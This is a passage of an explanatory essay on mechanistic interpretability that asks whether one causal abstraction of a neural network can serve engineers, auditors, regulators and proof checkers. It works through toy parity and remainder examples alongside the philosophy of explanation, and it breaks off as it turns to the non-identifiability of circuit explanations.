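# Can one causal model of a neural network serve every audience, or does each need its own explanation?

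## What it means to explain a network to different audiences

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are close to the ones the developers want. Nobody writes down the steps the trained network takes to reach an answer, and in a large network nobody can read them directly from the weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to recover those steps and state them as an algorithm a person can follow.

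Several audiences use explanations of a neural network, for different purposes. An engineer repairs the network, an auditor checks other people's claims about it, and a regulator decides whether it complies with a rule. A proof checker is a program that accepts a claim about the network only if every step of a formal argument for the claim is valid. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether one account could serve all four. Some hold that a single faithful model of the causes and effects inside the network could supply every answer, with each audience receiving the part it needs. Others hold that any model small enough to use leaves out something that another audience needs. There are also proposals for layered explanations, in which each account can be derived from the more detailed one below it.

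### One network and four questions

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. Its four inputs, x1 to x4, take the value 0 or 1. The first layer has four units, H1 to H4. H1 holds x1 − x2 when that number is positive and 0 otherwise, and H2 does the same for x2 − x1, so H1 + H2 equals the gap between the first two inputs. Call that gap a. H3 and H4 measure the gap b between the last two inputs in the same way. A second layer of four units and a single output unit then combine the gaps:

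Y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

The output Y is 0 when an even number of inputs equal 1, and 0.01 when an odd number do. Including Y, there are thirteen variables, and each of the four audiences can ask a different question about them.

Suppose somebody stores the weights to one decimal place and the network starts to output 0 for everything. The engineer asks what to fix. The weights of −0.99 are at fault because they round to −1, which removes the 0.01 gap that separates odd from even. Weights of −0.5 would have survived the rounding and left a gap of 0.5.

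The auditor has a document in which the developers claim that H1 and H2 together record whether the first two inputs match. To check whether she can reproduce that result, she needs the weights, the inputs the developers tried, and the rule they used to read a match from the two units.

The regulator does not allow the fourth input, x4, which might encode an applicant's sex, to influence the outcome. Flipping x4 always changes whether the count is odd or even, so the network breaks the regulator's rule.

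The proof checker receives the claim that Y never exceeds 0.01 for any inputs between 0 and 1, including fractions. Tests cannot prove this because there are infinitely many such inputs, but a short argument can. The difference |a − b| is at most the larger of the two gaps, and the sum a + b is at least the larger gap. So Y is at most one hundredth of the larger gap, and that gap cannot exceed 1.

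Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) built a scheme on this kind of difference in *Interpretable to Whom?*. They took up the argument that asking whether a machine learning system is interpretable makes little sense without saying to whom, and they sorted the parties around a system into six roles. Creators build the system, operators feed it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make decisions using those outputs. Decision-subjects bear the consequences, data-subjects are the people whose personal data went into training, and examiners audit or investigate. The engineer is a creator in this scheme. The auditor and the regulator are both examiners, even though the auditor asks whether a result replicates and the regulator asks whether the system complies. Roles are therefore a little too coarse to define an audience, and the questions a party asks and the decisions it must make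 define it better.

Tomsett and colleagues also distinguish an explanation, which is the information a system provides, from an interpretation, which is the understanding somebody gains from it. They expect that machines may increasingly fill the roles. A proof checker gains no understanding, so a shorter or friendlier account is of no use to it. Audiences' interests can also conflict. A lender may worry that an applicant who understands a scoring system well could game it, and Tomsett and colleagues suggest that owners might give different roles different levels of access. Two audiences can therefore receive different explanations for reasons unrelated to how much a model can hold.

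Some questions also fall outside any model of the network. In *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021), Yao distinguished four types of explanation: those that diagnose the inner mechanism, those that make an output understandable, those that tell people what to expect of a model in general, and those that justify using the model in its social setting. The last type depends on facts about institutions and people, so even a complete causal account of the network's insides would not provide it. Advocates of a single causal model can accept this.

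### Causal models, interventions and abstractions

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others, so anyone who has it can work out what follows when a variable changes. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding the rule that normally fixes it and leaving the other rules unchanged. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that, in an obvious sense, researchers already have all the low-level causal facts about a network. The weights, together with the function each unit applies, account for every aspect of its behaviour, but they do not give people an understanding of the principles at work. The parties to the debate therefore agree that one complete causal model exists, and they disagree about whether a much smaller one can serve everyone.

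A smaller model built from XNOR gates summarises the thirteen-variable network. An XNOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs match and 0 when they differ. The model has four binary inputs, A1 to A4. B1 is the XNOR of A1 and A2, B2 is the XNOR of A3 and A4, and C is the XNOR of B1 and B2. This model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a smaller causal model whose predictions under intervention match the network's.

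Testing that claim requires an alignment map, a rule that matches network activations (the values that units take on a given input) to values of variables in the smaller model. In Geiger and colleagues' map, each A corresponds to one x. B1 corresponds to the pair H1 and H2, and counts as 1 when the two units hold equal values. B2 corresponds to H3 and H4 in the same way, and C counts as 1 when Y is 0. The four units of the second layer correspond to nothing in the gate model.

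The formal condition compares two routes to the same place. On one route, someone intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates the result into the terms of the gate model. On the other, someone translates the intervention first and then runs the gate model. Write L for the network, H for the smaller model, i for an intervention on L, τ for the translation of results and ω for the translation of interventions. The abstraction is exact when, for every intervention i that ω covers,

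τ(Run(L under i)) = Run(H under ω(i))

The usual test is an interchange intervention. The researcher picks two inputs, a base and a source, runs the network on the base, and replaces some internal values with those the source produces. The table shows one such swap, with base (1, 1, 0, 1) and source (1, 0, 1, 1).

| Run | H1, H2 | H3, H4 | Y | B1, B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0 | 0 |
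| Source | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Base, with H1 and H2 from the source | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |

The network outputs Y = 0.01 on both unaltered inputs, which translates to C = 0. After the swap, both gaps equal 1, so their difference is 0 and Y drops to 0, which translates to C = 1. The gate model also predicts C = 1, because replacing B1 = 1 with the source's B1 = 0 makes B1 and B2 match. This agreement is informative because neither input produces C = 1 without the swap.

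Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such tests in which the network's output changes as the smaller model predicts. There are 256 ordered pairs of base and source for this network, and the map above passes on all of them. Suppose a researcher instead aligns B1 with H1 alone. H1 stays at 0 when the first two inputs are 0 and 1, even though they differ, so swapping only H1 often fails to transfer the information that they differ. This alignment passes on 176 of the 256 pairs, an IIA of 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for swapping nothing.

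The score's value as evidence depends on the restrictions placed on the alignment map, because abstraction is provably trivial if researchers may use any map they like. Anyone who plans to set activations by hand also needs to know that interchange interventions use only values that some actual input produces, and that this kind of abstraction guarantees agreement only within that range. For example, H1 and H2 never both equal 1 on a real input. If an engineer forces them both to 1, their equality would be read as a match, but the rest of the network behaves as though the inputs differed.

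Much empirical work uses circuits instead of full abstractions. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. In the small network, deleting the two second-layer units that carry a and b separately changes the output to |a − b|. This output still distinguishes odd from even on all sixteen binary inputs, so the remaining eleven variables form a circuit for that behaviour.

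Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network does, including under intervention. Whether this circuit is faithful depends on what we compare. Its odd-or-even verdicts match the network's perfectly, but it gives Y a value of 1 where the network gives 0.01, and the proof checker's bound does not hold for the circuit.

The gate model also has gaps. The regulator can get an answer from it immediately, because flipping A4 flips B2 and therefore C. The auditor can use it if it comes with the alignment map and the list of test inputs. But the engineer cannot find the 0.99 in it, and the proof checker cannot use it at all, because the model's inputs have no values between 0 and 1.

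### One causal story, told in parts

Different listeners can receive parts of one explanation, an idea Railton (1981) developed in *Probability, Explanation, and Information* to account for why short explanations succeed even though they leave nearly everything out. If a Geiger counter clicks near a rock, "the rock contains uranium" is a good explanation, though it omits radioactive decay and the workings of the counter. Railton argued that it succeeds because it conveys something about a far longer explanation that nobody has written, which he called the ideal explanatory text. For a causal process, this text would cover every node and link in the network of causes leading to the event, describe the mechanisms, and derive the laws involved, all at every level of analysis.

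A statement then explains to the extent that it helps a listener answer questions about the ideal text. This makes explaining a matter of degree and allows explanations to differ by audience. Railton noted that a fuller account may be out of place because the listeners already know too much, know too little, or have no time. Someone who could produce any part of the text would still tailor what they said to the occasion. He also answered the complaint that nobody has ever tried to write such a text, replying that scientists aim to be able to produce any part of it on demand, not to write the whole.

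David Lewis reached a similar position in his 1986 essay *Causal Explanation*, starting from causation. He held that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. His example is a car crash whose causes include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. One person says the tyre was the cause, another says the drunkenness, and a third blames the upbringing that made the driver reckless. Lewis thought they need not disagree about the history. They differ over which part of it matters for some purpose, such as finding what someone could remedy or whom to blame.

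Lewis also held that when someone asks why one thing happened rather than another, the answer should give the part of the causal history that made the difference. Asked why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford or Uppsala, he could say that Monash University invited him. He could not properly say that he likes places with good philosophy and plenty of trains, because that would also have been part of the history of a trip to Oxford. A rejected applicant who asks why the answer was no rather than yes is asking for this kind of information, and so is an engineer who asks why the network fails on one input but works on a similar one.

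Railton and Lewis both support the claim that true partial explanations of the same event fit together, because they all describe one causal structure, but neither claims that this structure has a compact description. Railton allowed that his ideal explanatory text might be infinite, and Lewis thought it very unlikely that anyone could know or convey the whole explanation of an event. Anyone who wants one small causal model for all audiences therefore also has to show, for each network, that its causal structure can be compressed.

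That further claim is true for the thirteen-variable network. A model that keeps the four inputs, the two gaps a and b as numbers, and the output rule for Y given above has seven variables, as many as the gate model, and it also matches the network on fractional inputs. It includes the −0.99 the engineer needs, and every line of the proof of the bound holds. The regulator can see that x4 matters, and the auditor can test the claim about H1 and H2 by reading a off their sum. The gate model had enough variables but didn't keep the right information. It is much harder to tell whether networks with billions of weights have any such middle-sized model, and the toy case gives no reason for confidence either way.

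Philosophers also disagree about whether a theory of explanation should take the audience into account. Lewis listed several ways an act of explaining can go badly: the information may be false, too thin, already familiar, or about the wrong part of the causal history, or the listener may get more than he can handle. He remarked that the same list would apply to telling someone about Melbourne's rail and tram network, and concluded that explanation has no special pragmatics. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) objects to separating explanation from pragmatics in this way. It observes that even interventionists, the philosophers who tie explanation to what would happen under intervention, motivate their theories by pointing to how useful causal information is, but then keep pragmatic factors out of the theories themselves.

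The objection has some force. If an explanation must fit its audience, then a shared causal model is only raw material for explanations. For example, an engineer who hands a regulator the seven-variable model has not yet explained anything. But someone who accepts this can still hope to derive every audience's explanation from one model, and the single-model view depends on that hope.

### Many models for many aims

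Biologists made the opposing argument well before interpretability researchers did. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) considered what he called the naive, brute-force approach to a complicated ecosystem, which would use perhaps a hundred simultaneous differential equations to represent every interaction faithfully. He argued that this would fail because there are too many parameters to measure, and because the equations have no analytic solution and would overwhelm even good computers. Even if someone did solve them, the answer would consist of symbolic expressions with no meaning for us.

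Levins thought that modellers must simplify, and that they cannot maximise generality, realism and precision together. Fishery biologists give up generality to get precise predictions about particular stocks. Physicists who move into biology often give up realism and write general equations with exact solutions. Levins preferred to give up precision and ask only whether a quantity rises or falls. Because any simplification might distort the result, he recommended treating the same problem with several models that simplify differently, and trusting the results they share.

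His reasons apply only partly to neural networks. The first doesn't apply, because the weights are known. Geiger and colleagues stress that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's variables with perfect precision, unlike those of weather, brains or economies. The second doesn't apply to any single input, since running the network solves its equations, but it does apply when someone wants a result that covers all inputs. The third, which concerns human readers, still applies in full. The plural view of network explanation therefore depends heavily on the limits of its audiences, and those limits differ. A proof checker can handle long, complicated formulas, but it may run out of computing time.

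Levins had another argument that depends less on the reader. Good summaries use what he called sufficient parameters, a few high-level quantities that stand in for many low-level ones. In his own work, changeable weather, patchy habitat and low productivity could all act on a species through one quantity, the uncertainty of its environment. This makes the theory powerful, but given only the uncertainty, one cannot tell whether the environment is changeable, patchy or unproductive. Similarly, in the gate model, B1 is 0 both when only the first input is on and when only the second is, so an audience that must know which one is on cannot find out from B1. Any real simplification loses some information like this, but it remains open whether a given audience needs it.

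Philosophers disagree about how strict the trade-off among generality, realism and precision is. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that in some cases the three cannot vary independently, so a necessary trade-off among them cannot exist. Jay Odenbaugh, in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, argues that their objection fails. Levins himself replied in 1993, complaining that his critics had turned a discussion of model building into a discussion of models. That seems to be the right reading of his 1966 paper, but it also narrows what the paper can prove. A trade-off that modellers face in practice, given their time and tools, does not rule out a single model that meets all demands, as the seven-variable model illustrates in a small way.

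Michael Weisberg read Levins similarly. In *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006), he took the core of Levins's paper to be a justification for using multiple idealised models. In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), he compared this practice with two other kinds of idealisation, which he defined as deliberately introducing distortion into a theory. Sometimes scientists distort for convenience and plan to remove the distortion later, and sometimes they strip a model down to the few factors that make the difference. In multiple-models idealisation, they build several models of one phenomenon, each with its own distortions, and do not expect a single best model to replace them.

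Angela Potochnik offers the strongest link between models and audiences. Her book *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) starts from the premise that humans are limited and the world is exceedingly complex, and describes science as an effort to depict and use causal patterns. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that understanding is the ultimate aim of science, and that a false assumption can promote it directly, without first leading to a truer theory. In a later talk, *Idealization and Many Aims*, she argued that researchers understand better when they idealise away causes that make a real difference but do not matter to their immediate interests. She concluded that any phenomenon will continue to have a variety of representations, each tied to a very specific aim.

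If Potochnik is right, the engineer's model and the regulator's model should keep differing no matter how much interpretability improves. But her argument is about understanding, so it may not apply to an auditor who wants to replicate a number or a program that checks a proof. A proof checker can't use false assumptions that help a person see a pattern unless someone also proves a limit on the error they introduce. In *Big Dragons on Small Islands*, Adrian Currie also suggested that Potochnik underrates highly particular explanations of how one thing came about. An applicant who wants to know why she was refused may well want that sort of explanation rather than a general pattern.

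Veit's *Model Pluralism* goes further than any of these writers. It claims that for almost any aspect of a phenomenon, scientists need several models to achieve a given goal. On that view, even one engineer with one question would need more than one model. Anyone who cites multiple explanations as evidence that each audience needs its own would then have to check whether they came from differences between audiences or from a single audience's need for several models.

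### Accounts stacked by level

The layered view is an attempt to keep what is right in both positions. It uses the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. Carlos Zednik, in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2021), matched the stakeholders of machine learning to these levels by the questions they ask. People affected by a system's decisions mostly ask what it does and why, while the developers who must repair it ask how it works and where in the system the work happens. Martina Vilas and colleagues (2024) drew on cognitive neuroscience to argue that research on the inner workings of AI systems should build explanations at several levels and connect them.

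The small network can be described by such a stack of four accounts. The bottom account consists of the weights and all thirteen variables. The second is the seven-variable model with numerical gaps, and the third is the gate model, which records only whether each gap is zero. The top account is a single sentence: the output is 0 when an even number of inputs are on. Each account follows from the one below it, at least for binary inputs, but does not contain enough information to reconstruct it. Levins had already described nested models like these, in which each model explains the quantities that the next one up takes as given.

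Causal abstraction gives the stack a standard of correctness, since someone can test each step between levels with interventions. Without those tests, a layered explanation is just several documents about the same network. The view is most vulnerable at these steps, because a regulator who reads only the top sentence relies on every map below it, including maps he will never inspect. The useful explanations also may not fit into a single stack. Lewis observed that there is no one right way of carving up a causal history, and two audiences may want to divide it in different ways, neither of which is a higher-level version of the other.

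### Rival and complementary explanations

Two explanations of the same network often differ for reasons other than their audiences. Rival explanations answer the same question but propose different algorithms or place the algorithm in different parts of the network. Complementary explanations answer different questions, and they can all be correct even though each omits something another keeps.

The small network has both rival and complementary explanations. One researcher says that H1 and H2 jointly record whether the first two inputs match, and a rival says that H1 does it alone. They are answering the same question, at most one of them can be right as stated, and interchange interventions favour the first by 100 per cent to 69. The gate model and the bound on Y are complementary. The gate model explains how the network tells odd from even, while the bound gives a limit on how large its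 output can get, so no experiment could support one and count against the other.

Differences between audiences produce only complementary explanations, not rival ones. Audiences differ in the questions they ask, while rival explanations by definition answer the same question, so adding an audience neither creates a rivalry nor settles one. An auditor who receives two incompatible accounts of where a network stores a piece of information has a problem even if she is the only reader. Sending one account to the engineers and the other to the regulator wouldn't solve it, because they would then act on claims that cannot both be true, and neither would be able to see the conflict.

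Rival and complementary explanations can be hard to tell apart in practice, because research teams rarely state the question that their explanation answers. A workable check is to look for an intervention whose outcome both explanations predict. If the predictions conflict, the explanations are rivals and the experiment can decide between them. If there is no such intervention, they are probably complementary. The check is less useful when two explanations attribute different algorithms to the network but agree on every test that anyone has run. They are still rivals, because their claims about the network conflict, but an auditor cannot choose between them using the usual evidence.

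## A worked example of when two correct summaries fit in one smaller model

Complementary explanations do not conflict, but they may not fit together in any model smaller than the one they summarise. An example using remainders shows when they do fit. Suppose a network contains a hidden variable H, which takes the values 0 to 5 equally often and determines two outputs, P and R. The output P is the parity of H (H mod 2), which is 0 when H is even and 1 when H is odd. The output R is the remainder after dividing H by 3 (H mod 3).

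| H | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

An engineer works only on P, and an auditor checks only claims about R, so each can replace H with a smaller summary. The engineer needs to know whether H is odd, and the auditor needs to know which of the groups {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5} contains H. A variable with n equally likely values carries log₂ n bits, so the engineer's summary carries 1 bit, the auditor's 1.585, and H itself 2.585.

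Both summaries are correct and follow from the full model, but no smaller model can provide both, because together they determine the value of H. A shared model must separate any two values of H that differ in P or R. Two values that agreed on both would have to differ by a multiple of 6, and no two different numbers from 0 to 5 do. The shared model must therefore keep all six values separate, which makes it equivalent to H.

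### Setting a variable that has several ways to reach its value

The engineer's summary is a good causal model of P but useless as a model of R. If the auditor uses it to ask what happens to R when she sets the parity to 1, she gets no definite answer. H could be 1, 3 or 5, so R could be 1, 0 or 2, which are all the values it can take.

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, describe the same problem in medicine. They imagine researchers who conclude that high total cholesterol causes heart disease, without knowing that the total combines LDL, which causes the disease, and HDL, which prevents it. In their invented figures, a patient with medium total cholesterol has a 0.8 probability of heart disease if LDL is high and HDL is low, but 0.1 if LDL is low and HDL is high. The probability across their whole population is about 0.48. A drug that brings total cholesterol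 to medium could therefore help patients or harm them, depending on the levels of LDL and HDL it produces.

Someone who has to predict the effect of that drug can give the whole range, average over the possibilities using prior beliefs, or admit to not knowing. Spirtes and Scheines warn against giving one of the possible numbers as though it were the only one. They point out that a randomised trial would produce just this kind of answer, because its results would not show that they depended on how the treatment changed the total. Experiments on networks can go wrong in the same way. If a researcher always sets the parity to 1 by copying activations from inputs where H is 3, R will be 0 every time, and she may conclude that odd parity causes R to be 0.

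Spirtes and Scheines then change the figures so that both ways of reaching a medium total give a 0.3 probability of heart disease. Setting total cholesterol now has a definite effect on heart disease, but still not on another illness in their example. The probability of that illness is 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low. A cardiologist could therefore safely use total cholesterol as a variable, but a doctor treating the other illness could not.

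### Two cases where a smaller model serves both

Now let H run from 0 to 7, and let the engineer ask which quarter of the range contains H while the auditor asks which half. The quarters are {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6, 7}, so the engineer's summary carries 2 bits. Anyone who knows the quarter can work out the half, so this summary also serves the auditor, and it needs one bit fewer than the 3 bits of H. The explanation has simple layers, with the quarter derived from H and the half derived from the quarter.

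A different kind of saving is possible when H runs from 0 to 11 and the two people ask the original questions about parity and the remainder after dividing by 3. The values 0 and 6 give the same answers to both questions, as do 1 and 7, and so on up to 5 and 11. A summary with six values, H mod 6, therefore serves both people. It carries 2.585 bits, exactly one bit less than the 3.585 for H. The layers branch because the parity and the remainder both follow from H mod 6, but neither follows from the other.

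| Values of H | Questions | Smallest summary that answers both | Bits saved | Does one answer determine the other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | H mod 2, H mod 3 | 6 values, 2.585 bits | 0 | No |
| 0 to 7 | Quarter, half | 4 values, 2 bits | 1 | Yes |
| 0 to 11 | H mod 2, H mod 3 | 6 values, 2.585 bits | 1 | No |

These cases show that one audience's summary can be a layer above another's when the more detailed summary determines the less detailed one. Both audiences can share a smaller model when the coarsest summary that answers both their questions is smaller than the original model.

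The saving comes entirely from dropping distinctions that no audience needs, so adding an audience cannot increase it. If a regulator also wants to know whether H is at least 6 in the last case, the shared summary goes back to twelve values and the saving disappears. A single audience that needs H in full has the same effect, however little the others need.

### Which differences matter to whom

Applying the rule requires a way to decide when two values are interchangeable. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, provide one for images that influence a target behaviour. They group two images together if intervening to show either one gives the behaviour the same probability. In their main example, a horizontal bar in the image makes the behaviour more likely. A vertical bar predicts the behaviour just as well, but only because a hidden factor influences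 both, so adding a vertical bar to an image does not change the behaviour's probability. The causal grouping therefore has only two groups, images with a horizontal bar and images without one. A different target behaviour could require a different grouping of the same images.

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, drop the predefined target and group causes by their influence on everything measured downstream. They prove that this grouping is the coarsest one that keeps all the causal information. They combine two groupings by taking the coarsest grouping that keeps every distinction in either of them, which is the shared summary in the rule above. When H runs from 0 to 5, its values fall into two groups if only P is of interest, three if only R is, and six if both are.

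Under these definitions, every difference in probability counts, however small. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, object that the right grouping also depends on what the model is for. In their invented example, Marlboro smokers die before 50 with probability 0.026, and smokers of other brands with probability 0.024. Chalupka and colleagues' method keeps the brands separate because of this trivial difference. It also merges dying before 50 with dying after 90, because the two outcomes happen to be equally likely for each smoking habit.

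Kinney and Watson instead merge outcomes that are equally valuable to the decision-maker, and they sort actions into those with the highest expected value and all the rest. With their payoffs, not smoking has the highest expected value, about 1,947, so Marlboro and other brands both fall into the inferior group. That grouping is right only for someone willing to give up smoking. A smoker who has ruled out quitting needs to distinguish between the brands, because the same tables give an expected value of 1,772 for Marlboro and 1,729 for other brands.

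Kinney had already argued for a similar standard. *On the Explanatory Depth and Pragmatic Value of Coarse-Grained, Probabilistic, Causal Explanations* (2018) denies that, when the relationship between cause and effect is probabilistic, a more abstract explanation whose cause is better proportioned to its effect is always deeper. It proposes setting the level of detail by what the information is worth to a particular person making a particular decision. *Getting the details just right* (2018), his account for general readers, gives the example of a life-insurance agent considering a smoker. If she never insures smokers, the number of cigarettes he has smoked is worthless to her. If she would insure a light smoker, she should be willing to pay for the number, and an explanation of his lung cancer that includes it is better for her.

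This standard changes the result for the original example. Suppose the auditor will act only on whether R is 0, and does not care whether it is 1 or 2. Then the values 2 and 4 are interchangeable for both people, and so are 1 and 5. The shared summary needs only four values, {0}, {3}, {2, 4} and {1, 5}, and carries about 1.92 bits instead of 2.585. So it is worth finding out which decisions two audiences face, as well as which questions they ask, before concluding that they cannot share a smaller model. If the auditor's decisions change and she later needs to tell 1 from 2, she will have to go back to H, because the smaller model does not preserve that difference.

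Kinney's standard is controversial among philosophers. He mentions that Laura Franklin-Hall has described a criterion for the right amount of detail that doesn't depend on anyone's interests as a kind of holy grail for philosophy of science, but he doubts that it is worth looking for. The remainder example gives some support to both positions. Once we fix the questions, arithmetic alone determines the size of the smallest shared summary. But the choice of questions depends on people's interests, and it determines whether that summary has four values or six.

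### Models that are correct for some queries

Standard definitions of causal abstraction exclude ambiguous interventions. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call this requirement the abstract invariance condition. It lets two detailed values share a value in the smaller model only if they have the same downstream effects. They note that people who use abstractions usually assume the condition, although it is hard to verify and likely to fail when someone compresses data without considering it.

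One way to relax the condition is to judge the smaller model one query at a time. Xia and Bareinboim count a smaller model as an abstraction for a query if it gives the same answer as the detailed model, even if their answers to other queries differ. The parity model qualifies for "what will P be if we set the parity to 1?" but not for the same question about R. Developers could sensibly label explanations for different audiences this way, stating which queries each summary answers correctly instead of calling it faithful without qualification.

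In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) build this idea into a general theory in which the definition of an abstraction always includes a set of queries. They also report that researchers have not agreed on when to use each of several closely related notions of abstraction. Two teams could therefore mean different things when they claim to have a causal abstraction of a network, so an auditor would need to ask about the queries as well as the test results.

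The other way to relax the condition is to average over the details the smaller model leaves out. Xia and Bareinboim illustrate this with three insurance plans. The insurer approves claims with probability 0.9 under plans 1 and 3 and with probability 0.1 under plan 2. A data scientist labels plans 1 and 2 "cheap" and plan 3 "expensive". Moving a customer to a cheap plan has no definite effect on claim approval, because the probability is 0.9 under plan 1 and 0.1 under plan 2.

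Xia and Bareinboim interpret the instruction as a random choice between the two cheap plans, weighted by how often each insurance company normally sells them. One company sells plan 1 four times as often as plan 2, and the other does the reverse. The probability of approval on a cheap plan is then 0.74 at the first company and 0.26 at the second. Xia and Bareinboim prove that their construction gives consistent answers to every query stated in the smaller model's terms, as long as interventions are interpreted as averages of this kind.

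The averaging has two drawbacks. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan it sells. The smaller model needs an extra direct link from the company to approval, because knowing the company now helps predict which cheap plan it sold. A reader could mistake that link for a separate mechanism. The averaged answers also suit some audiences better than others. A regulator comparing the two companies can use 0.74 and 0.26, but a customer choosing between two cheap plans needs 0.9 and 0.1.

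In the remainder example, R is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 whether we average over the odd values 1, 3 and 5 or the even values 0, 2 and 4. The averaged model therefore shows no effect of parity on R, which is correct for a random choice among the odd or even values. But it could easily mislead an engineer who makes a single edit, because two of the three ways to turn a given even value into an odd one change R.

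### Separate models that have to agree

We could let each audience keep its own causal model and specify how the models must agree, instead of looking for one shared model. D'Acunto and Battiloro (2025) develop a mathematical version of this idea in *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge*. They treat every causal model as a subject's imperfect representation of the world, and consider it ill-posed to ask for the one true causal description of a system. Two subjects can communicate directly only if some more abstract model is consistent with both of their models under intervention. They translate what one subject knows into this common model, and then into the other subject's terms. Subjects without a direct link can communicate through others, but each intermediary's perspective filters what gets through.

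Their formal tool is a sheaf, which attaches information to each point of a network and specifies how information at neighbouring points must match. Their theory covers continuous variables, but the central idea also applies to H. When H runs from 0 to 7, the engineer's quarters and the auditor's halves have a useful common abstraction, the halves. When H runs from 0 to 5, parity groups 0, 2 and 4 together and 1, 3 and 5 together, while the auditor's grouping puts 0 with 3. A summary coarser than both must therefore put all six values into one group, so it contains no information about H. The same is true when H runs from 0 to 11, even though H mod 6 would serve both audiences. Two audiences may therefore be able to share a smaller model and still have no common language made up only of what both already know.

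*Networks of Causal Abstractions* (D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa, 2025) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a whole network of such models to agree perfectly, assuming the links between the models are consistent. The researchers also built a trading system of five agents from real returns on industry portfolios at two levels of aggregation, and their method recovered the links between the agents with high precision. Because they had put those links there, the result shows that the method can find a consistent structure when one exists, but it is not evidence that independently written explanations of a neural network would form one.

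Agreement can also be weak evidence that both parties are right. The engineer and the auditor in the original example agree perfectly on their one-group summary, and would still agree if one of them were wrong about H. The claim that there is no unique true description also fits neural networks poorly, since the weights are already a complete description against which to check any summary. It better fits the situation of an outside auditor who has no access to the weights.

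### One large model, read in parts

Defenders of a single causal model can answer the remainder example without making the model smaller. They can write H as the pair (P, R) and let the engineer read P and the auditor read R. The full model still has six possible states, but neither reader has to think about all six at once. This resembles Railton's idea of giving listeners parts of a longer explanation. Writing H as a pair also removes the ambiguity in the intervention, because "set the parity to 1" can now mean "change P and leave R alone". For an even H, that means adding 3 and wrapping round after 5, so that 0 becomes 3, 2 becomes 5 and 4 becomes 1. The engineer could not have worked this out from the parity summary, but whoever maintains the full model can supply the instruction.

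This reply is strong when the parts are independent. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka and colleagues give a precise condition for independence, using a simulated population of neurons that responds to images. A horizontal bar triggers a pulse of activity with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar triggers a rhythm with probability 0.8. The two parts do not interact, meaning that the probability of any combined response is the product of the separate probabilities. A researcher who cares only about the pulse can therefore ignore vertical bars. She could not ignore them if the two bars together suppressed the pulse, because a horizontal bar could then trigger the pulse only in images without a vertical bar.

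We can't assume that a network divides this cleanly. Chalupka and colleagues state that almost all the systems their definitions cover have no smaller cause-and-effect pairs of this kind. But that count includes systems with arbitrary probabilities, in which the exact equalities that the definition requires would be coincidences. Trained networks are not a random sample of those systems, and many audiences could accept an approximate division. Researchers still have to show that a network is modular before they tell an audience that it can safely read only one part.

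Matching the network's answers may also not be enough to show this, because a smaller model can answer a set of queries correctly without its parts corresponding to parts of the network. Lorenz and Tull define a stronger kind of abstraction in which each mechanism in the smaller model corresponds to a specific arrangement of mechanisms in the detailed one. An engineer who wants to replace one part of a network needs something like this stronger correspondence. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions achieve it.

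Some questions also need every part, even when the parts are independent and the answer is just yes or no. Suppose a regulator asks whether H, which runs from 0 to 5, is at least 3. The answer is yes for 3, 4 and 5, which are the pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2), and no for the other three pairs. Neither P nor R alone determines the answer, so the regulator has to read the whole model or trust someone who has.

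The difficulty grows with the number of parts. If H runs from 0 to 30,029, we can describe it by its remainders after dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Six audiences could each read one small table, with 41 rows in total across the six tables. But anyone who asks whether H lies in the upper half of its range needs all six remainders and a calculation that combines them, which a person could do with a pocket calculator. If a real network had thousands of parts that interacted in less regular ways, it might take a computer program to hold the whole model and answer questions that depend on many parts at once.

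That would preserve one version of the single-model view, since every audience's account would follow from a single causal model. Levins's concern about the limits of human readers would still apply to the people who use those accounts, because they could not check for themselves that the program had derived them correctly. A proof checker could check this if somebody supplied a formal derivation for each account.

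## An XOR network with thousands of explanations that pass the same tests

In the remainder example, the engineer and the auditor needed different summaries because they asked different questions. Now suppose a single reader wants to know how a network computes its output. If only one explanation passes the usual tests of faithfulness, it is a natural starting point for every other audience too, but if thousands pass, someone has to choose among them first.

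Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations pass the same tests. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard. The term comes from statistics, where a model's parameters are identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions allow only one set of values. They knew of no research on circuits that explicitly assumes explanations are identifiable, but they collected examples of researchers writing about "the circuit" for a behaviour, as though there could be only one.

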